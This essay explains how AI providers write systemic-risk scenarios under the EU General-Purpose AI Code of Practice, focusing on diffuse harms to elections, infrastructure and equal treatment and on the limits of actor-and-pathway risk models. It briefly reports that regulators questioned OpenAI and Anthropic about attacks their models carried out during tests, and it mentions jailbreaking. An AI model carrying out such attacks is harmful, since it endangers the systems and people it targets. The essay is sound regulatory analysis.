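# Writing scenarios for diffuse societal risks from general-purpose AI

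## What the EU Code of Practice means by a risk scenario

In European AI regulation, a risk scenario is an account of how a powerful AI model might cause large-scale harm. Companies that develop the most capable models write these scenarios before they release a model in the EU, and use them to work out what to test, how bad the harm could be and whether to go ahead. The scenarios are fairly easy to write when a particular person causes the harm, for example by building a weapon or breaking into a network, but much harder when the harm is an election in which many voters got slightly wrong information from many different products.

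### The law behind the Code

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts some duties on every provider of such a model, and heavier ones on providers whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of harm on the scale of a market or a society. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives the threshold for the heavier duties as 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) used in training. Providers of models above it must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

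The Act leaves open how a provider should do this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do it. Only one of its three chapters, the one on safety and security, concerns systemic risk. In that chapter, "the Code" from here on, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for companies that sign.

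Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing makes enforcement more predictable, because the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show by other means that they do. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who chaired the drafting call the safety and security chapter a way of complying with one subset of the obligations, and adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied.

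Article 3(65) of the Act, which Samwald and colleagues reprint, defines systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of companies and users from the model's developer to the people who encounter its output. Examples in the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, include disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a chain reaction that could affect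 an entire city.

The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

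The Commission usually starts by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents that demonstrate compliance. If those documents are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate the model under Article 92. The first requests went out in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to the 29th and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, to the 24th. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since he writes as a representative of providers. The safety questions Mondaq lists covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release, but not scenarios.

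Asked on 11 September about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks that their models had carried out during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Enforcement of the safety rules has so far centred on harms with an identifiable source and victim. It is not yet clear how strictly the AI Office will read a scenario about elections or public services.

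### From a list of risks to a decision

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says it applies only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters less for scenarios because signatories to the Code commit to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues describe that assessment as a sequence of steps, which can be illustrated with a model that sometimes gives voters the wrong registration deadline.

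Under Measure 2.1, the provider first lists possible risks from five broad types, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents, and then decides which of them are systemic. Risks to democratic processes are among the examples it must draw on, but how far it must address them is contested. Legislators who negotiated the Act protested in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the drafters had made addressing such risks voluntary. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

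Under Measure 2.2, the provider then writes scenarios for each risk it has identified. One scenario might describe a close regional election in which a chatbot and a dozen other products, all using the same model, give the same wrong deadline.

The provider then analyses the risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, from literature reviews, incident databases or interviews, and runs evaluations on the model itself. Under Measure 3.3, it also models the risk by specifying, in a structured way, the pathways by which the risk might materialise. This modelling must build on the scenarios. In this example, the provider would trace how a wrong deadline gets from the model into a product and then to a voter, how many voters check it elsewhere, and what happens to those who do not.

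Measure 3.4 covers estimating a risk's probability and severity. A verbal score such as "moderate" is enough, as is a matrix that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The estimate is for the risk as a whole, but a scenario describes only one way the risk might materialise. A provider with three election scenarios therefore still has to judge what share of the risk they cover and how far they overlap, and the Code has no rule for making that judgement.

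Finally, under Measure 4.1, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, often using systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk defined in terms of model capabilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider has to mitigate it and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The parts of the analysis may overlap, and the provider may have to repeat them, so a scenario from Measure 2.2 is best treated as a draft. If interviews with election officials show that most voters learn their deadline by post, the provider should revise the scenario before anyone estimates its probability.

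### How little the Code fixes

The Code contains little about scenarios, although much depends on them. Measure 2.2 is a single sentence committing signatories to develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", for each identified risk. The glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which is close to circular. Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues specify details such as 256-bit encryption for model parameters and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but they leave the provider to decide whether a scenario needs an actor, a time span, an affected population or any numbers.

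The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Part of the purpose of identifying risks is to make it easier to analyse them later and decide whether they are acceptable. Together, these passages suggest that a scenario is good enough if someone can use it to model the risk, estimate the harm and reach a decision. It must give an evaluator something to measure, however long or vivid it is, and a dry paragraph might be enough. This test is an inference from the wording, and the AI Office has not announced it as a rule, but it is the most usable standard in the text. Under the Code's principle of proportionality, the level of detail in documentation should also match the size of the risk.

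The appendices contain a few more hints. A provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and so skip some of the work, only if it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model and meets other conditions, including one on benchmark scores. Vague scenarios make the first condition too easy to meet. Another appendix covers elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Testers must at least match the abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", so the drafters apparently had in mind a scenario with a misuser. The glossary's remark that people often use "risk modelling" and "threat modelling" interchangeably also suggests this. But the elicitation appendix also requires testers to match the model's expected context of use, which involves no misuser, so the Code also allows for scenarios about ordinary use.

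As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance on the form of scenarios. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce that discusses how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 session on monitoring after release and on clauses that let a provider respond to a competitor's unsafe release, but does not mention scenarios. There is a case for leaving the form open, because the methods are new and a format fixed in 2025 could well have required scenarios for every kind of harm to be built around a weapon-maker or a hacker. The drawback is that a provider and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether three paragraphs on elections are enough, and the Code's text does not settle the question.

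### Harm with no single attacker

Diffuse harm is harm that builds up from many acts, users or systems, with no single attacker or incident that accounts for it. Some invented examples:

- **Elections.** Millions of people ask chatbots to summarise party programmes. The summaries lean slightly one way, none of them enough to mislead anyone badly, and over a campaign the lean shifts what voters believe the parties stand for.
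- **Infrastructure.** Electricity, hospital and payment companies all use one model for scheduling. After a routine update its advice changes a little, each company makes a sensible adjustment, and the adjustments together overload a supplier that they share.
- **Rights.** Caseworkers in hundreds of benefit offices read applications in summary. The summaries omit helpful details more often for disabled applicants, and every single refusal looks defensible.

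*Collective Societal Risks*, from the Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes much the same thing: risks that arise as people use AI products and that build up through repetition and scale. It argues that such risks largely fall between the categories of EU law, even when every system involved is lawful. That seems a little too strong for the most capable models, since Article 3(65) covers negative effects on society as a whole, but there is no agreed method for assessing such effects for those models. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places a related duty on large online platforms, which must assess the systemic risks of their services and take effective measures against them. The Commission used the DSA in December 2026 to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence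 pushback* (2026) reports.

Whose interest the harm sets back also matters. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, gives the example of a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour who faces discrimination because of the system suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across the people of colour the system affects. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including people who never encounter the system. Here, that is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

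According to Smuha, societal harm tends to appear late and to come from widespread or repeated use. Many parties contribute to it, including the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that uses it, and networks of organisations. The individuals who could complain often do not, because they may not know what happened (the knowledge gap problem), their loss may be too small to justify a legal challenge (the threshold problem), or they may have consented in exchange for some benefit (the egocentrism problem). Providers should therefore expect complaints and court cases to reveal only part of the diffuse harm.

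Harm is "diffuse" because of how it comes about, whereas "societal" describes who suffers it. The refusals in the benefit offices have diffuse origins, but they cause both collective harm to disabled applicants and societal harm to equal treatment. Smuha also counts a setback as harm only if it is wrongful. Every company in the infrastructure example acted reasonably, so it is doubtful whether her definition covers this case, though a blackout would plainly matter under the AI Act.

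Analysts usually divide AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. They also propose a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology shapes people's surroundings and incentives, and how those in turn shape decisions about the technology. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which on one much-debated reading helped bring the war about.

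In practice, the perspectives differ in how much changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the risk. Deterring a criminal or making an engineer more careful would substantially reduce the risk from misuse or an accident, but in many structural cases a change like this would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off.

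The categories overlap, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a class of risks defined by the importance of their structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 illustrates this. The car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. Competitive pressure thus contributed to a crash that looked like a failure of machine vision. The harm in the benefit offices could also have both technical and structural causes. The skewed summaries are a technical fault, and a scenario that described only that fault would suggest only a better model as the remedy. But caseworkers could catch many of the omissions if they had time to read the full applications, and Smuha observes that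 in public bodies with large backlogs, a thorough review of an AI system's output becomes merely a source of delay.

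## Deciding which diffuse risks need a scenario

Under the Code, a provider writes scenarios only for the risks it has identified as systemic. If it decides a harm is not systemic, the Code does not require it to evaluate, model or estimate that harm either. This decision matters most for diffuse harms, because the Code lists only four risks that every signatory must assess, and few diffuse harms fall under them.

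### Two routes to a scenario

A signatory must identify the four specified risks whatever it thinks of its own model, so including them needs no argument. Diffuse harms rarely fall under these four. Harmful manipulation covers the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong registration deadline by mistake. Cyber offence covers attacks on critical infrastructure, but companies that overload a shared supplier by following similar scheduling advice are not attacking it. The skewed summaries in benefit offices don't obviously fit any of the four.

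These harms are assessed only if the provider puts them on its own list of candidate risks. In Appendix 1.1, Samwald and colleagues set out five types of risk for this list, concerning fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole. They add examples that signatories "will draw upon", including democratic processes, critical sectors and infrastructure, non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, the environment, false content and concentration of power. A provider therefore has to consider these examples when compiling its list, but it may still conclude that none is systemic for its model.

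To decide, the provider looks at the sources and nature of each candidate risk. Sources are factors that might cause a risk, such as discriminatory bias, a tendency to "hallucinate" (state false things as fact) or the number of people who use products built on the model. Under nature, Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which repeat the legal definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale.

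Six further characteristics are contributing rather than essential. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise quickly, set off chain reactions, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors or events to do disproportionate damage. Diffuse harms often grow with reach and are hard to reverse, but many are slow and have a large number of small causes. That doesn't rule them out, because the Code sets no minimum number of contributing characteristics. A provider that rejected an election risk only because the damage takes a whole campaign to build up would be wrongly treating speed as essential.

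### Why specificity is the hard test

It is usually easy to show that a diffuse harm spreads at scale, but much harder to show that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A chatbot from several years ago could also get a deadline wrong or leave something out of a summary.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read the requirement:

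- **The kind of harm is new.** Weaker models must not cause it at all. This would exclude far too much, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk is higher.** Weaker models may cause the same kind of harm, but its probability and severity, taken together, must be significantly greater with the most advanced ones.
- **The capability is present.** The harm only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as producing text, even if weaker models can do it too.

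Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be as open as the last reading, but they conclude that the level of risk is what counts. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and its preamble describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also assume that high-impact capabilities do not include generic ones like text generation. Awkwardly, this means a severe harm is not systemic if advanced and weaker models cause it to about the same degree. Whether a harm counts as systemic can also change while the harm stays the same, because the most advanced model may lose that status when a stronger one appears. Hacker and colleagues call this the moving target problem.

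### A risk that passes: discrimination at scale

The evidence on whether discrimination gets worse in more advanced models is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which larger models trained with human or AI feedback showed less of certain explicit biases, but also research in which implicit bias seemed to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it (*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025).

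Hacker and colleagues think discrimination passes anyway, in large part because organisations use the most advanced models for more purposes and people trust them more. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work in the benefit offices. Suppose an older model leaves out a helpful detail in 3% of disabled applicants' files and 1% of other files, and a newer one does so in 2% and 1%. The newer model is fairer per file, but only ten offices used the older model, while 400 use the newer one because it is the first to summarise long files well enough to be worth buying. If each office handles 1,000 files from disabled applicants a year, the higher omission rate for disabled applicants adds 200 omissions a year with the older model and 4,000 with the newer one.

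If the offices had switched to the newer model because it was cheaper, the provider would have shown only that its model has a large reach, and reach alone probably does not make a risk specific to a capability. A provider that relies on this argument should therefore have some evidence of why customers adopted the model.

The market test is easier to meet for some kinds of discrimination than for others. Biased hiring tools match people to the wrong jobs, and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital, so both have measurable economic effects. Benefits are not bought and sold, so a provider would need the broader reading that Hacker and colleagues favour, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the Union market. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, since the definition still seems to require a separate impact on the market. In practice, a provider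 can identify discrimination across all these uses as one risk and treat the benefit offices as one scenario under it.

### A doubtful risk: false information about voting

False information is a weaker candidate because newer models tend to produce less of it. Hacker and colleagues cite a comparison that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are old, but this test depends on the direction of the change. If the most advanced models get registration deadlines wrong less often than weaker ones, the risk looks lower at the frontier.

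One reply is that the remaining errors do more damage. An advanced model may state a wrong deadline confidently and cite a plausible source, so a voter may be less likely to check it. Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow argument at best. The argument from adoption might also help, although they don't use it here. If people began asking chatbots about elections only once the answers became good, the number of misled voters could rise while the error rate fell. A provider that accepts this argument for discrimination needs a reason to reject it for elections.

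The market test adds a second doubt, because a lost vote has no obvious price.

According to Hacker and colleagues, whether false information is riskier in advanced models depends on the concrete scenario and on how the model presents the information. But the Code requires a scenario only after the provider has identified the risk, and the provider may need something like a scenario earlier, to judge whether the risk qualifies. The sensible solution is to write a paragraph about each doubtful candidate before deciding. For the wrong deadline, that paragraph would describe who asks, what they see and whether they check it. Writing this much is enough to show that the provider lacks evidence about whether people check.

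### How the list changed between drafts

The drafters changed their minds about discrimination. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and a risk of persuasion and manipulation that covered election interference and loss of trust in the media. CDT (2024) still complained that the draft dealt with discrimination last and too narrowly, and left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content. The draft's terms for describing risks also suited diffuse harm, since the actor behind a risk could be "none" and its speed could be gradual. The final Code mentions only high speed and the outsized effect of a few actors or events.

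The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five "selected" risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still one of them, and election interference came under harmful manipulation. Signatories only had to consider a second group of "additional" risks, such as privacy infringements, other large-scale effects on democratic processes, and failures that follow when a whole system relies on a few models.

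The drafters also published how they made their selection. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether the risk was recognised in major international frameworks, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. They accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. They selected discrimination on this basis, which makes it harder to argue that model providers cannot assess it.

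In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues asked signatories to select the risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Discrimination had moved to the optional list, which had a new and weaker title, "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". The drafters also made risk tiers mandatory only for the selected risks, according to their summary of changes, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. However, the preamble states that providers still have a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks where there is no specific commitment.

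The final Code dropped the optional list and made discrimination and democratic processes examples that signatories must draw on. This gives both more weight than they had in the third draft, but gives discrimination less than it had in the first two. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, welcome the final version for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks, but Appendix 1.4 still singles out four. European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) that democracy-related risks appear only under harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 also names democratic processes. Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise, which seems right.

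### The dispute over scope

CDT objects to the specificity test itself. A model already has to cross a threshold that the Act treats as a strong predictor of systemic risk, and CDT sees no reason for each risk to pass a second test. CDT argues that the most advanced models amplify existing risks through their scale as well as through new capabilities, and that the Act recognises both. CDT also notes that providers must report serious incidents, which include infringements of EU law on fundamental rights. A provider could therefore have to report a harm it was never required to assess.

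The third version's drafters said they made the list optional because other parts of the AI Act and other laws were better suited to these risks. CDT finds gaps in each of those laws. The Act's duties on fundamental rights mostly apply to finished AI systems, and many systems built on a powerful model are not high-risk under the Act. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage only the risks they can reduce through the system's design or technical information. The Digital Services Act requires assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not cover a model provider that runs neither. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

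CDT goes a little too far in concluding that the system maker's duty misses risks that stem from the model. The company that sells summaries to benefit offices could compare them with the full files and flag omissions. But it can't see whether the same omissions occur in products from other companies, and the model's provider is better placed to find out.

Leaving rights optional had effects beyond the provider's own assessment. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups pointed out that external assessors would look only at the risks a provider had identified. Providers could also argue that they did not need to share information about unselected risks with companies building on their models.

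Those who wanted a shorter list worried about the burden on companies and a loss of focus. According to Tech Policy Press, one participant in a workshop on the drafting said that Europe had to ask less of AI companies or it would miss out on innovation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues more carefully that provisions going beyond the Act would use up limited risk-management resources without clear added value. Torchio and Goodger also accept that too broad a definition of systemic risk could burden developers enough to hold back even low-risk models.

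Limited resources can also support the opposite conclusion. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, the model-sharing company Hugging Face said that effort spent on the draft's chosen categories would likely leave too few resources for risks with more recent evidence.

The worry about measurement is more serious, and experience with the Digital Services Act supports it. The law's list of systemic risks is open-ended, and Hacker and colleagues report criticism that this exposes its interpretation to political pressure and negotiation by platforms. They also describe what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the convergence problem, in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model a systemic risk legitimately but get incompatible results, with no principled way for regulators or companies to choose between them. A provider could spend a lot on an election risk and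 still not know whether it had done enough.

This is a good reason not to demand a precise threshold for every societal risk, but a much weaker reason not to identify the risk, because the Code allows estimates in words and matches the level of detail to the size of the risk. More specific categories would also make the limits of the duty clearer. The European Partnership for Democracy wants a separate category for civic discourse and elections, with threats such as voter suppression, forged election records and opaque use of AI by public authorities. Providers would have more to assess than under the present Code, but a list of specific election threats is much clearer than "risks to society as a whole". Torchio and Goodger also want the next review of the Code, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the appendix.

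### Recording the choice

The provider is the first to judge which risks its own model poses, and each risk it identifies means more work. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the second draft for giving providers wide discretion to decide whether election manipulation met the threshold. The final Code gives them similar discretion over every diffuse harm outside the four specified risks.

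The first risk assessments under the Digital Services Act are a precedent for how companies may use such a margin. CDT cites an early analysis that found platforms had concentrated on risks from what users post and given too little attention to risks from the design of their own services. A model provider could make the same mistake by listing only the ways bad actors might misuse its model.

Torchio and Goodger write that signatories must document the identification process in their frameworks and model reports and publish summaries. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted. From a bare list of identified risks, neither the AI Office nor the public could tell whether a provider had rejected discrimination on evidence or never considered it. A useful record also includes the rejected and doubtful candidates, with the test each one failed or did not clearly pass. The entries below are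 invented and cover the three examples used so far.

| Candidate risk | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the Union market? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in summaries of applications | Probably: offices adopted the model because it handles long files | Yes for jobs and credit; for benefits, only on the broader reading | Identify; write full scenarios |
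| Wrong election deadlines | Doubtful: fewer errors than older models, but users may check less | Doubtful: no direct economic effect | Write a short scenario; test whether users check |
| Overload from shared scheduling advice | Probably: operators did not trust weaker models with this task | Yes: interrupted power, care and payments | Identify; write full scenarios |

These decisions can change. When a provider compiles its candidate risks, it must take into account what it has learned from post-release monitoring, serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. Under the Code's precautionary principle, it should also extrapolate from current rates of adoption. If election offices reported voters arriving with the same wrong deadline, or if many more people began asking chatbots how to vote, the provider would have to reconsider the doubtful entry.

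## Testing whether an actor-and-pathway scenario fits

Once a provider has identified a systemic risk, it has to choose a form for its scenarios. The best-developed form, the actor-and-pathway scenario, comes from work on misuse. It names an actor, the steps the actor takes, the model's help at each step and the resulting harm. This form works well for a criminal group that uses a model to break into hospital networks, but less well for many diffuse harms. The easiest way to see why is to build such a scenario and examine the assumptions behind its numbers.

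### How risk modellers build the scenario

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into setting out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. A hazard is a source of risk, such as a model's skill at writing malicious software. A test score measures only the hazard. A model that is very good at writing malicious software can add little to the damage from cyberattacks if its users can't get past their victims' defences.

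The most detailed public version of the format comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by sorting possible attacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, existing lists of each give 560 combinations, too many to model. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets, and mostly keep those that have been common or in which AI would help attackers most.

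For each remaining combination, they work backwards from the harm to the things that must have happened first, and keep splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary. They then calculate the model's "uplift", which is the difference between two risk estimates. The first is the risk without AI, based largely on historical records. For the second, they ask experts how each number would change if the attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on a standard test.

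Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and estimated that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For one of the attacks, nine experts made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. The experts disagreed far more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities, which have to lie between zero and one. This is a bad sign for diffuse harms, because many of the things an analyst has to estimate there are quantities, such as how many people use a product and how often.

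### The arithmetic

The core of the format is one multiplication:

expected events per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of step 1 × probability of step 2 × …

In an example with invented numbers, twenty criminal groups each try to break into a hospital network twice a year. An attempt has three steps: getting a staff member to open a malicious file (probability 0.5), gaining control of the network (0.2) and locking the patient records before anyone notices (0.3). The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2 a year. If a new model raises the probability of the second step to 0.4, the expected number doubles to 2.4. If each successful attack costs €3 million on average, the expected damage rises from €3.6 million to €7.2 million a year.

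If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack rises from about 70% to about 92%, rather than doubling, so a provider has to say which of these quantities it is reporting.

A model can also change the other numbers. If it made these attacks easy enough to attract ten more groups, the expected number would rise to 3.6. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor explained most of the uplift in the nine cyber scenarios.

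Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if success at one step is related to success at another. Suppose ten of the groups are skilled and ten are not. The skilled groups succeed at the second step with probability 0.35 and at the third with probability 0.5, and the unskilled ones with probabilities 0.05 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but the expected number of attacks is now 1.8, because the groups that get through the second step are mostly the skilled ones, which are also better at the third. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. They don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of actors, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

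*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, criticises most current risk models for treating their parameters as independent. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others, so a new release may raise several probabilities at once. The paper also warns that many methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, since they model only some of the possible scenarios. SaferAI's formulas likewise leave out a "leak" term, the usual allowance for routes to harm that nobody has thought of.

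### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The formula fits only if the harm meets four requirements. An analyst needs an identifiable initiator to count actors and attempts, and steps that come in order to multiply probabilities. Counting events per year requires events that someone could date, and estimating the change from 0.2 to 0.4 requires harm that someone can trace to the model. Cyberattacks usually meet the first three requirements and partly meet the last.

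#### An identifiable initiator

Nobody initiates the harm when millions of voters read chatbots' party summaries that lean slightly one way. The voters ask innocent questions, the companies behind the chatbots want accurate answers, and the model's provider may not know that some of the products exist. An analyst can still enter a number of actors into the formula, but the choice is arbitrary. It could be millions if the voters count as actors, a dozen if the products do, or one if the provider does. Adjusting the attempts per actor can keep the total the same, but the scenario no longer shows whom to deter or whose skills to imitate in a test, which was the point of naming an actor.

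Even a sudden and obvious harm can lack an initiator. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023), gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash". Trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, and according to the paper, no one in particular was primarily responsible. A scenario for a crash like this could include a precise date and loss, but it would have no sensible entry for "actors".

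#### Steps in order

In the infrastructure example, electricity, hospital and payment companies all follow one model's scheduling advice, and each reacts to the others' changes. Because a change at the hospital is partly a cause and partly an effect of a change at the power company, there is no order in which to multiply the probabilities.

More elaborate methods have the same difficulty. SaferAI combines its steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. Analysts can add time periods to the network, or simulate the companies individually and let them react to each other, but then they have much more to estimate. Even without loops, a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs of parameters that might depend on each other, and one with ten has 45.

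#### An event with a date

Critch and Russell mention lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health even though the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. An analyst who counted each meal as an event would find almost no damage per event, and might wrongly conclude that the total was small too.

Slanted election summaries have this problem too, and their effects don't simply add up. A shift of 2,000 votes could decide a region where the margin is 1,000, but not one that a party wins by 50,000. An average damage per summary would hide this difference, which is most of what a reader would want to know.

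This difficulty also arises outside AI. Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, argue that engineers designed most existing methods to evaluate discrete events or component failures. Risks can also begin with slow changes that make a system more vulnerable, such as rising sea levels or growing dependence on one piece of infrastructure.

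#### Harm traceable to the model

To calculate uplift, an analyst compares the risk with and without the model. This is difficult even for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was used in an attack. As attackers come to use AI for everything, it will also become harder to find out how often they would succeed without it.

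The comparison is even harder for a wrong registration deadline. A voter may have read it in a chatbot's answer, heard it from a neighbour who used a different chatbot, or found it on a website whose author copied it from a third chatbot. Responsibility is also spread along the value chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the problem of many hands. The paper, which is about AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps), argues that duties that rely on providers to disclose information don't adequately deal with it.

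If the harm can't be traced, the model's contribution may look like zero when it is only unknown. A provider can still ask its new model and an older one the same questions and compare the answers. This measures how much the answers differ, but not how much that difference affects how people vote.

### How far these failures matter

Murray and colleagues intend SaferAI's method for the Code's four specified systemic risks. They don't claim that it covers more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. Jackson and colleagues likewise leave labour displacement and algorithmic bias out of scope, though they think some of their questions may carry over. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats effects on the labour market and human autonomy as systemic risks, in a separate section from malicious use and malfunctions.

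In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic works and concluded that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. This suggests that many societal risks break the assumptions of an actor-and-pathway scenario. However, the review deliberately described what scholars had written without judging whether it was plausible, so its conclusion is good evidence of how researchers think about these risks but weaker evidence of how the harms would occur.

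Some parts of the Code focus on actors. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the abilities of relevant misuse actors. Measure 5.1 requires safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, and its examples are jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and retraining a model to remove those restrictions. A provider could read these passages as a reason to put an attacker into every scenario.

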